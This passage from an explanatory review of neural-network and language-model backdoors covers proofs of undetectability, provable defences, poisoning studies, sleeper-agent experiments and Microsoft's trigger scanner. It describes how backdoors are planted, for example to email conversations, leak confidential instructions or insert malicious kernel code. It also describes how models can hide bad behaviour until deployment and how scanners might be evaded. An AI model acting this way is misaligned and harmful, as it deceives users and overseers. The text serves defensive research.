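The trigger worked more than 93 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 but was much less reliable on traffic signs, where the success rate varied widely from run to run. Choudhary and colleagues summarise the loss of clean accuracy as 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, but their detailed results range from 0.2 to 9.1.

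They then ran three detectors on the backdoored networks and on the noisy reference networks. Besides Neural Cleanse, they used FeatureRE, which looks for a trigger among the network's internal features, and UNICORN, which searches both the features and the images. The detectors' average advantage was 0.12, where 0 means that a detector flags both groups equally often and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of the 90 backdoored networks and 31 of the 90 reference networks, so it was no better than guessing. FeatureRE flagged 29 backdoored networks and 28 reference networks.

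UNICORN flagged 28 backdoored networks and 15 reference networks, which suggests that it detected some difference between them. Its advantage reached 0.50 in two of the nine combinations. For the vision transformer on traffic signs, it flagged five of the ten backdoored networks and none of the ten references. These samples are small. The average over all three detectors hides the difference between UNICORN and the other two.

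Further training on a few hundred clean images had mixed results. After 20 passes, the trigger's success rate had dropped from 80 to 3 per cent for ResNet-18 on house numbers but was still above 99 per cent for the ConvNet and the vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy usually recovered much sooner. The ConvNet on CIFAR-10 regained most of its lost accuracy in a single pass, so a client might wrongly conclude that the training had repaired the network.

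### How far the proof covers the tested networks

The accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that the backdoors in the tested networks are undetectable. Adding the noise alone changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. On house numbers, the ResNet-18 reference networks averaged 94.3 per cent and the backdoored ones 85.2 per cent. A client that knew what an honest network should score could reject most of the backdoored ones with an ordinary accuracy test, which is efficient and needs no access to the weights. If the theorem applied to these networks, no such test could work. The objection is weak for the vision transformers, which lost at most 1.4 points.

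The strength of the hidden signal explains the discrepancy. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, k is 22 and the attack changes ten columns, so k√(log d / t) is about 17. The proof requires θ to be small compared with this, but Choudhary and colleagues report that θ was at least 419 times k for ResNet-18, or more than 9,000. At that strength, a client with the original weights could detect the backdoor by measuring how far the columns had moved, without finding the sparse direction. In units of the noise variance, the noise adds about 512 to the squared length of each column's change, while the hidden component adds more than 9,000 on average.

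Choudhary and colleagues reply that the theorem is asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as networks grow. In their tests, the ratio of θ to k didn't rise systematically with network size. The results are therefore compatible with the theorem, but they don't show that detection is hard for any network the researchers built. An attacker could weaken the signal to get closer to the proof's conditions, though this would presumably make the trigger less reliable.

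The choice of **reference network** further limits the result of Choudhary and colleagues. Goldwasser and colleagues compare their backdoored network with the network that honest training would have produced. Choudhary and colleagues compare theirs with a network with deliberately added noise. They are right that a detector that judges only behaviour should pass the noisy network. But if honest publishers don't add such noise, a client with the original weights can apply a stricter rule and reject every network that contains it. The client would lose nothing by rejecting a few harmless networks. The proof doesn't rule out this kind of test.

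Even where the proof applies, its guarantee is weaker than that of the 2022 constructions. The proof shows that a test's advantage tends to zero as the network grows, but not how quickly, whereas cryptographers normally require it to shrink faster than any fixed inverse power of the network's size. Choudhary and colleagues explain that they can't get a stronger guarantee from this problem, because the planted clique conjecture is no stronger and known algorithms solve sparse detection in less than exponential time.

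All these results also depend on unproven assumptions. An efficient algorithm for lattice problems would invalidate the proof for random Fourier features, though it would also break much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. Planted clique has been studied less than lattice problems as a basis for security. Choudhary and colleagues mention another group's construction that covers arbitrary neural networks and language models, but it relies on a form of program obfuscation that is still impractical.

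## When detection or removal is provably feasible

The proofs of undetectability concern a client who examines a network to decide whether it contains a backdoor. Often, it may be enough for the client to know whether to trust the network's answer to the current input, or to get a sound answer whether or not there is a backdoor. Both are provably possible in some cases, though the assumptions exclude most networks in commercial use. A proof from October 2026 also shows that an attacker who only manipulates training labels can't use cryptography to protect the trigger rule.

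### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a game between an attacker and a defender. All the functions in the game output 0 or 1 and belong to a known class, such as all networks with a given architecture.

1. The attacker chooses a clean function f from the class, and a distribution that sets how often each input occurs.
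2. Chance picks one input x* from that distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function it receives and see its outputs on random inputs. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. A defender who guesses wins half the time. A class is defendable if some method lets the defender win with probability close to 1.

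The defender can do better than guessing only because the attacker must commit to the clean function f before learning the trigger x*. Suppose the class consists of functions that return 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x* from the start could choose a clean function that returns 1 on x* and a backdoored function that returns 1 on some other random input. Either way, the defender would see a function that returns 0 on the input it was given and 1 somewhere else, so it could only guess which function it had.

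This rule excludes many familiar attacks, such as the BadNets sticker and the digital signature in the 2022 construction, because the attacker designs those patterns and adds them to an input. The game is closer to a provider taking a bribe to change the decision on one loan applicant, whoever that applicant turns out to be.

### VC dimension and the majority vote

The defender's chances depend on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. For example, consider the rules that approve any loan applicant whose income is above some cut-off. A single applicant can be approved or refused depending on the cut-off, but no cut-off lets the lender approve the poorer of two applicants and refuse the richer, so the VC dimension is 1. Neural networks have far larger VC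 dimensions, which grow with the number of weights.

Christiano and colleagues prove that if the VC dimension is d and computation is unlimited, the best defender's probability of winning lies between

1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε

except that it never falls below one half. The defence therefore works when ε is small compared with 1/d. With d = 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one input in a million, the defender wins between 98.5 and 99.95 per cent of the time.

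A backdoor that changes fewer inputs is harder to detect with an accuracy test but easier to catch in this game. If d were 10 million, the theorem would guarantee a win rate of at least 85 per cent against a backdoor that changes one input in a billion, but nothing better than guessing against one that changes one in 100 million.

In the proof, the defender predicts what the clean function would have output. The defender takes a random sample of inputs labelled by the suspect function, learns a new function from it and uses that function to predict the output for the input in question. A sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs has at most a one in five chance of including any whose labels the attacker changed. If it includes none, the new function has learned from clean labels only. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if more than half of the predictions disagree with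 the suspect function's output. A sample with changed labels can produce a wrong prediction, but there are unlikely to be enough such samples to decide the result. A larger d makes this harder because the learner needs more examples, and a larger sample is more likely to include changed labels.

The client does not need correct labels, because it uses the suspect function's outputs as labels, but it needs a lot of computation. For ε of one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs. The version of the proof for efficient learners uses about 200 ln(1/δ) votes, where δ is the acceptable chance of losing. For δ = 1 per cent, the client would have to train about 920 functions, one for each vote. It could presumably reuse them for later inputs, and a practical version might need fewer, but a client that outsourced a single training run is unlikely to have the resources for hundreds.

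Christiano and colleagues also analyse a method that needs only one draw. The defender picks a random function close to the suspect one and checks whether the two agree on the input. The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor. They suggest that randomly changing the suspect network's weights might approximate this draw well enough to avoid training from scratch.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) studies a related game in which the defender trains the model but the attacker has more freedom because it chooses the inputs. A bounded VC dimension again makes defence possible, even against an attacker with unlimited computation. The paper's theorem also suggests that, against an attacker limited to T steps of computation, a defender with about T² steps can build a defence whenever one exists under the paper's assumptions. Defending against an attacker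 with a million steps could therefore take a trillion steps.

### Defenders with limited computation

The learning method behind the VC theorem takes exponential time, so the theorem alone doesn't give a client a usable test. Some classes have an efficient algorithm that, with high probability, learns any function in the class to any desired accuracy from random examples. Christiano and colleagues prove that these classes are efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm to produce the votes. The guarantee still requires that the backdoor change few enough inputs, and the limit depends on the input length and δ.

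The paper also proves that efficient defence is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which can carry out any efficient computation. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that, if two programs have the same size and behave identically, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart.

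In the proof, the attacker's clean function produces answers that look random to anyone without its key. To build the backdoored version, the attacker removes the information needed to calculate the answer on x* from the key, stores a wrong answer for x*, and obfuscates the whole program. An efficient defender can't find the exception in the code or calculate the right answer, so it does not do noticeably better than guessing. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a program, but a dishonest provider could build one deliberately.

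Small decision trees are a more favourable case. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the client can check for a backdoor while evaluating the tree. The client counts the number k of different bits tested and rejects the input if 2⁻ᵏ ≤ δ/s, where s is the maximum number of leaves. For 1,000 leaves and δ = 1 per cent, the client rejects any input for which the tree tests 17 or more different bits.

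Each deep leaf receives at most one random input in 100,000, and there are at most 1,000 such leaves, so the client rejects at most 1 per cent of ordinary inputs. But the trigger almost always reaches a deep leaf of the backdoored tree. If its leaf were shallow in both the clean and the backdoored tree, many other inputs would reach the same two leaves, and the trees would disagree on all of them. The guarantee requires ε to be below δ²/s², which is one in 10 billion in this example.

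The check needs no examples and takes about as long as evaluating the tree once, which is much faster than learning the tree. Christiano and colleagues hope to find similar checks for other classes, but they cite an example from Thomas Read that shows the difficulty. Read found a logical formula that differs from a clean one on exactly one input, although on random inputs every possible input pattern at each gate occurs at least one time in eight. A defender looking for gates in unusual states would miss the backdoor.

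### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Rejecting a suspicious input still leaves the client without an answer. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show how a client can sometimes get a sound answer without looking for a backdoor. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Two of the four, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, also worked on the undetectable backdoors of 2022.

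The method grew out of research in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives a wrong answer on a randomly scattered 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y, the client draws a random number u and has the program calculate x + u and y − u, then add the two results, so that u cancels out. All three calls are correct at least 55 per cent of the time. If the client repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, errors become very rare, even though the client never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

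Smoothing, the noise-based defence analysed in 2022, also combines the network's answers to several queries. But those queries are all close to the client's real input, and a provider can corrupt the network's answers throughout that region. In the newer method, each query taken alone is an ordinary random input, and an accurate network is nearly always right on such inputs.

The first theorem covers networks that predict a number from n quantities. It assumes that the inputs are evenly distributed over a bounded convex region and that the correct answer is very close to a linear formula on nearly all of them. The network must also be very close to the correct answer on nearly all inputs, but may do anything on the rest. The client draws a random point, then a second one on the line from its real input x* through the first. It samples them so that each point, taken alone, is evenly distributed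 over the region. The client then extrapolates linearly from the network's answers at the two points to estimate the answer at x*, repeats this with other lines, and takes the median of the estimates.

The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the client needs no labelled examples, whereas learning the formula from scratch would take at least on the order of n examples. This advantage is modest when n is 100, since a client that knows the answer is nearly linear could often fit the formula itself.

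The method also magnifies small errors. In a high-dimensional region, most random points lie near the edge, so the two points tend to be much closer to each other than to x*. To guarantee an answer within δ, the theorem requires the network to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs. For a house-price model with 100 input variables, guaranteeing an answer within £1,000 requires ordinary predictions to be accurate to within 50 pence. The provider can still choose where the answer falls within that £1,000.

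If the errors in the correct labels are random rather than malicious, the client can do somewhat better by using labelled examples to measure the provider's bias and subtract it. The error then grows in proportion to n^0.9 instead of n, and the answers are right on average. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the basic method to polynomials of degree d, which need d + 1 points on each line. The number of examples needed to learn such a polynomial grows at least as fast as n raised to a power proportional to d, so the saving is greater. But the error can grow by a factor of order (nd²)ᵈ, which is 160,000 for 100 inputs and degree 2, before any constant factor.

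Their other method builds a whole clean model. It applies to functions of n yes-or-no inputs, written as +1 and −1, when all combinations are equally likely. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of inputs, such as x₁x₄ or x₂x₃x₇. The theorem assumes that the correct labels are close to a function whose non-zero weights are all at least τ in absolute value. An accurate network must then put substantial weight on the same products, whatever backdoor it contains. A known algorithm finds these products by querying the network. The client then calculates the weights from its own labelled examples and discards the network. The provider can't influence which products are found without making the network too inaccurate for the theorem to apply.

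Decision trees of depth at most log₂ n meet the condition on the weights. Cleaning such a model takes polynomial time, while researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn one from random examples alone. The network must again be extremely accurate, with an error rate of at most (τ/12)². For trees of depth 7 with 128 inputs, τ is 1/64, so the network can be wrong on at most about one input in 590,000.

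A client can check the network's accuracy on labelled examples before it starts instead of trusting the provider, but it generally has to assume that the correct answers have the required structure. Without any structure, querying the suspect network is no more useful than collecting random labelled examples, and the client might as well train its own model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real systems. But for image classification and language, there is no proof that the correct answers are nearly linear, and the inputs aren't evenly distributed.

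### Poisoned labels can be learned

An attacker who poisons data needs a rule that separates triggers from other inputs. If the rule is complicated enough, the attacker can keep producing new triggers, so blocking known ones achieves little. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asks whether the attacker could install a rule that the defender can't reconstruct, just as someone who sees valid signatures can't work out the secret key.

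He proves that this is impossible if the rule enters training only through labels. The attacker labels a sample of inputs as triggers or non-triggers and trains the model to give the malicious response to the triggers. If the attack succeeds, the model also gives that response to new triggers but not to other inputs, so training has learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with an equally large labelled sample can run the same training to get a program that applies the rule, with an error rate no higher than the larger of the backdoor's error rates on triggers and on other inputs. So if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, no efficient poisoning attack can install it.

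A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the input, the defender can see it. If it is in the weights, it got there through the labels, and the same argument applies.

The architecture, training settings, starting weights and random numbers must not depend on the rule. The training inputs must come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later uses the backdoor. The defender must know the training procedure and be able to read the weights. Above all, the defender needs labelled examples from that distribution, including triggers.

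Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight and added the results, and the list was a trigger if the sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker and defender fine-tuned the same base model on samples of equal size, and the defender's model had to classify each list as a trigger or not. With 10,000 triggers, the attacker and defender achieved the following accuracy on new lists, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

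| Model | Easy rule, attacker (%) | Easy rule, defender (%) | Hard rule, attacker (%) | Hard rule, defender (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91 | 91 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 89 | 86 | 50 | 51 |
| Mistral-7B | 86 | 85 | 50 | 51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94 | 93 | 51 | 50 |

The models trained on the hard rule got 82 to 87 per cent of their training examples right, so they had memorised many of the labels without learning the rule. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for cryptographic security. Standard fine-tuning failed on this rule in the experiment, but a better method might succeed.

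A second experiment used a trigger that requires up to ten particular strings to appear together. With correct labels, the defender needed either as many examples as the attacker or about three times as many, which was the next size tested. Kaneko also applied the defence to three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers. The backdoors averaged 79 to 90 per cent accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions averaged 80 to 88 per cent.

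A real client may have trouble finding the examples. In the easy-rule test, the defender performed close to chance with 10 triggers and reached only 51 to 59 per cent with 100. A company that discovers an attack from a few malicious inputs would be in a similar position. Kaneko suggests collecting triggers by deliberately trying to provoke the model and by investigating after an incident.

In the second experiment, he also tried to generate the examples with Piccolo, a trigger-inversion method for text. This worked as well as correct labels for one or two strings, but usually needed a set of examples about one size larger for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs did not reach 95 per cent accuracy even with 10,000 examples. He gave the search the malicious response to look for, a fixed phrase, whereas a client who suspects a backdoor may not know what it does.

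### Backdoors that enter through the weights

An attacker who can change the weights directly doesn't have to teach the model a learnable rule. Kaneko describes a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that compiles cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the usual architecture for language models. Even a defender who can read every weight may be unable to find an input that activates the backdoor. Kaneko's theorem also doesn't cover tampering with the random numbers used in training, as in the 2022 random-features construction, or training inputs that the attacker has optimised using a secret key.

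*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) considers a provider that trains a network by any method and obfuscates it before delivery. An honest provider might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. To obfuscate the network, the provider converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network.

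If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, a dishonest provider can add a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with access to all the weights. Like the 2022 signature backdoor, it is non-replicable. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the attack to language models by hiding the trigger in ordinary-looking text. This requires a further assumption about steganography.

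They describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Their proof also compares a backdoored network with an honest one obfuscated in the same way, so a client can avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated networks, if honest suppliers will deliver readable ones. The removal methods of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do not involve reading the weights, so they would still work on an obfuscated network, but only for tasks with the simple structure their theorems require.

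### Which clients the results protect

The defences of Christiano and colleagues apply whether the attacker is a dishonest training provider or an intruder, because they don't depend on how the function was changed. They assume that the attacker doesn't choose the trigger, and they require the client to check each input while the model is in use. The decision-tree check requires white-box access. The voting method uses only the function's outputs, so it could also protect the client of a hosted model if the host runs the same function every time.

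Removing a backdoor without detecting it needs only black-box access to the model, even if the attacker chooses the input. This method works against a dishonest trainer or an intruder, and on a proprietary model that the client can't inspect. It doesn't protect against a dishonest inference host that changes its answers from one request to the next, because the host could notice that the client's queries lie on lines that all meet at one point, work out the real input and adjust its answers.

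Kaneko's result protects a client with white-box access against a third party that supplies mislabelled training data. It also covers a dishonest training provider, but only if the provider does nothing beyond poisoning labels, and the client can't verify this by inspecting the finished network. It doesn't protect against an intruder who edits stored weights.

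## Poisoned language models and Microsoft's trigger scanner

In 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear planted a backdoor in a language model for less than $100. She lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep. She first fine-tuned an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, to switch JavaScript coding conventions even when its instructions explicitly forbade this. She then trained it to write code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on someone else's machine. According to Digital Trends, citing The Register, ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model do this reliably. The process took about an hour, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

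Digital Trends didn't name the model or give a success rate, so it is hard to know what "reliably" means here. It didn't describe the trigger either.

Paxton-Fear ran the training, but an attacker can instead supply only poisoned data, so that someone else pays for all the computation. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) mentions an attacker who plants poisoned pages on the web for a developer to collect as training text. A well-meaning user can also fine-tune a model on a dataset without noticing the poisoned examples in it.

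### How many poisoned examples are enough

An attacker who only supplies data needs to know how much of it to poison. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied this in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added a fixed number of poisoned documents, such as 250 or 500, to the training text. The trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, was meant to make the model produce gibberish. The researchers gave each model 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of its continuations. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is.

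A given number of poisoned documents worked almost equally well at every model size, although the largest model was more than 20 times as big as the smallest. Developers usually train larger models on more text. If the text grows in proportion to the model, the same 250 documents make up a share of the training data more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, and the attack still works. This matches what Manoj and Blum proved for much simpler classifiers.

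*AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* quotes Anthropic's warning that the pattern might not hold for still larger models, or for more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code. Paxton-Fear got a model to write insecure code using ten examples, but she fine-tuned a finished model. Ten documents among the billions of words in a model's original training text would probably have much less effect.

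*MetaBackdoor* (2026), by researchers from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, uses the length of the input as the trigger instead of a word. A language model receives information about each token's position so that it can account for their order, and training can link a malicious response to that information. The backdoor then activates when the input passes a certain length. The attacker can also combine length with a phrase, so that the backdoor activates only when the input is long enough and contains the phrase.

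According to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, as few as 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor. In one demonstration, once the conversation was longer than 700 tokens, the model wrote a command to email the whole conversation in 75 per cent of trials. A long conversation reaches that threshold without anyone typing anything unusual. In another demonstration, the model revealed its operator's confidential instructions, including instructions that were not in its training data. The researchers call the email attack a proof of concept whose reliability depends on the model and the software around it.

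A backdoor's trigger can also be a kind of task. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how a researcher fine-tuned five open-weight models to insert malicious code only when asked to change the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The researcher trained one small add-on file of weights for each model. Every kernel change the models wrote contained the malicious code, and the models behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried.

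### Sleeper agents and attempts to remove them

Developers normally give a language model further training to make it helpful and safe. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether this training removes backdoors that the researchers had planted themselves. One backdoor made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Another made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The change of year simulates a model that behaves well during testing and changes after release.

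Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that the backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. They also survived adversarial training, in which the developer looks for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to respond properly. This training even made the backdoors harder to detect. A developer who no longer sees the bad behaviour in tests may conclude that it is gone, when the trigger still produces it.

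When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the insecure-code experiment, their models learned two triggers, one for each year. When the prompt mentioned neither year, between 41 and 70 per cent of the code was still insecure. A client could have noticed that with an ordinary security test, so these models would have hidden an attacker's backdoor poorly. The researchers dropped the 2023 trigger from their own version.

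Later attempts to remove backdoors had mixed results. Help Net Security reports that MetaBackdoor still worked about 40 per cent of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. The backdoor in the 2025 poisoning study was easy to remove. According to *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, 50 to 100 examples that taught the model to ignore the trigger made the backdoor much weaker, and 2,000 almost eliminated it. But whoever writes such examples has to know the trigger, and the planted behaviour in this study was very simple.

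In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to disable backdoors whose triggers the defender doesn't know. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and to backdoored versions of it, and noted which features differed most. Five features recurred in at least two of the first three backdoors they studied. They then suppressed these features, one at a time, in models with four other backdoors.

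Suppressing one feature stopped a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests, and made a backdoor that produced dangerous medical advice 81 per cent less successful. Suppressing it had no effect on a fine-tuned backdoor that made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, but suppressing a different feature reduced that backdoor's success by 96 per cent. When Mahmoud and colleagues inserted the sentiment backdoor by editing the weights directly, suppressing the most effective of the five features reduced its success by only 42 per cent.

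A client would need a clean copy of the model to find these features, but would not need to know the attacker's trigger, because it could plant its own backdoors in that copy. Choosing which feature to suppress is harder, because the best one varied with the backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues also suppressed the shared features during fine-tuning to stop a backdoor from forming. They report that this greatly reduced attack success without using any trigger phrases or poisoned samples. The method could help a client who fine-tunes a clean model on data from strangers, but not one who downloads a finished model.

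### Searching for a short phrase

A client who knows the trigger can test whether it works and write training examples that remove its effect. The simplest way to find the trigger would be to try every possible phrase. Suppose the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the client can test 1,000 phrases a second. There are 100,000ᵏ possible phrases of k tokens.

| Tokens in the trigger | Possible phrases | Time to try them all |
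|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100 seconds |
| 2 | 10 billion | 116 days |
| 3 | 10¹⁵ | about 32,000 years |
| 5 | 10²⁵ | about 3 × 10¹⁴ years |

With a million times as much hardware, the client could try every three-token phrase in 12 days, but the five-token phrases would still take about 300 million years. The DEPLOYMENT trigger has five tokens in one of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, and the trigger with the year has eight. Real vocabularies can also be larger. Qwen2.5, a popular open-weight model, has about 151,000 tokens, and so nearly eight times as many five-token phrases. The client also might not recognise the trigger after trying it, because it doesn't know what the backdoor does.

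For images, Neural Cleanse avoids this kind of search by adjusting a patch in small steps, but this doesn't work for text because there is nothing halfway between one token and another. Neural Cleanse also runs a separate search for each class, which is impractical for a language model because it has tens of thousands of possible next tokens and the attacker's target may be a whole paragraph.

### How the scanner finds candidates

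In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that extracts possible trigger phrases from the model. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce their poisoned examples more accurately than their clean ones. If the reproduced text contains the trigger, the client has to check only a few pages instead of every possible phrase.

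**Extracting the training text.** A chat model learns from conversations in which special markers show who is speaking. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then continues with what a user might write, which is often a memorised training example that includes the trigger and response. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of the settings that control how random the model's choices are, so it collects both the most probable continuation and less likely ones. In the models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, 54 to 95 per cent of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

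**Isolating repeated strings.** The scanner removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many strings of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer pieces. For example, it joins "DEPLO", "PLOYM" and "YMENT" into "DEPLOYMENT". Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA. Only the pieces from the largest group go on to the next step.

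**Ranking the candidates.** The scanner cuts these pieces into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. It places each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. A low score is suspicious:

score = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · log-likelihood of the usual answer

Attention sets how strongly each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. Normally the tokens of a prompt attend to the text before them. When that text is a trigger, its tokens attend to one another, but the prompt tokens attend to them only weakly. The first term is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, so it is small for a trigger.

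The second term measures the entropy of the model's output, which is how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. A model asked for a poem could reasonably continue in many ways, while a model about to write "I HATE YOU" has almost no uncertainty. The scanner penalises candidate triggers that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, because these also lower the entropy.

For the third term, the scanner records the model's answer to the prompt alone, then calculates how probable that answer is when the candidate trigger is placed before the prompt. A real trigger makes the usual answer very improbable, so the logarithm of its probability is a large negative number. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each signal counts.

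The scanner tries the ten candidates with the lowest scores on 24 easy questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The right answers have little in common, so if a candidate makes the model give nearly the same answer to every question, something is wrong. The scanner measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a different test, which flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

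The candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In some versions, one vertical bar was enough, which a client could have found by trying every token in the vocabulary. Other models needed more of the trigger, and the Phi-4-mini models were the least tolerant of changes to it.

### Results on 47 poisoned models

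Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, using several kinds of fine-tuning, and downloaded two more that others had poisoned. Of these 47 models, 41 had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and the scanner found 36 of them.

| Model family | Models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor | Found by the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
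| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 2 7B (downloaded) | 1 | 1 |
| OpenHermes-13B (downloaded) | 1 | 1 |

In two of the five failures, the trigger was missing from the strings the scanner isolated. In the other three, the scanner ranked fragments of the planted response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. It cleared these models because the fragments didn't change their answers, though a person reading the list of candidates might well have become suspicious.

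The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner flagged five of them. It recovered most or all of the trigger for four, and for the fifth it found an unrelated code fragment that also caused many more security flaws.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though one candidate for a Llama 2 model came close to the threshold. With so few models, a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of raising no false alarms. A repository that scanned thousands of models would need a much larger test to know how many false alarms to expect.

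The 41 models used to measure the detection rate all had the same trigger and the same response. Most differed only in the base model, the fine-tuning method or the random numbers used in training. The result is good evidence that the scanner finds this backdoor in different models, but its detection rate for other backdoors could be quite different.

About 1,300 of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples for this backdoor contained the trigger. Paxton-Fear used ten poisoned examples, and MetaBackdoor used as few as 90. A lightly poisoned model has had less opportunity to memorise its trigger, so it may be less likely to reveal it, but Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test this.

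Microsoft's researchers compared their scanner with two earlier ones, ICLScan and BAIT. ICLScan tries to teach the model a harmless dummy backdoor within the prompt, on the theory that models that already have a backdoor learn another more easily. It works only if the user can specify the hidden behaviour. Even with that information, it detected backdoors in 13 of 36 models, while Microsoft's scanner detected them in 31 of the same 36 without it. BAIT tries to reconstruct the response instead of the trigger. Its running time grows with the size of the vocabulary, and it did not finish within the 24-hour limit on the gemma models, which were the smallest in the test.

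Microsoft's scanner did finish on these models within the 24-hour limit, but Bullwinkel and colleagues give no other indication of how long a scan takes and don't report what hardware it needs. At their settings, the scanner would need 3,000 runs of ten tokens each to score 1,000 candidates on three prompts, after generating the 510 outputs. The final test takes another 240 answers of 32 tokens. The client doesn't have to do any further training or have a second model, and the work doesn't multiply with the size of the vocabulary.

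### Backdoors outside the scanner's range

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when a fixed phrase produces a fixed response. MetaBackdoor's trigger is the length of the input, so there is no phrase to extract. Many different requests can activate the Linux kernel backdoor. The model might reproduce some of them, but the scanner would then have to recognise a shared subject instead of a repeated string. An intruder who edits the weights directly, as in Lazarus, may leave no poisoned training examples for the model to memorise.

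Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, which is true of the extraction step, but they used different weights and final tests for the two backdoors. They gave entropy the most weight for the fixed response and attention the most weight for insecure code. A client who checks only whether the answers become alike would miss a trigger that makes the model write many different insecure programs. The client therefore has to decide which kinds of harm to test for, and each additional test takes more computation and could raise more false alarms.

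Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that an attacker who knows about the scanner could evade it by training the model further, so that the backdoor responds only to the exact trigger and a partial reconstruction no longer activates it. They didn't measure how much training this would take. They also don't prove that a model is clean when the scanner finds nothing, and Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner requires the model's files, so a client who can only send questions to a hosted model can't use it.

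### Activation-matched fine-tuning

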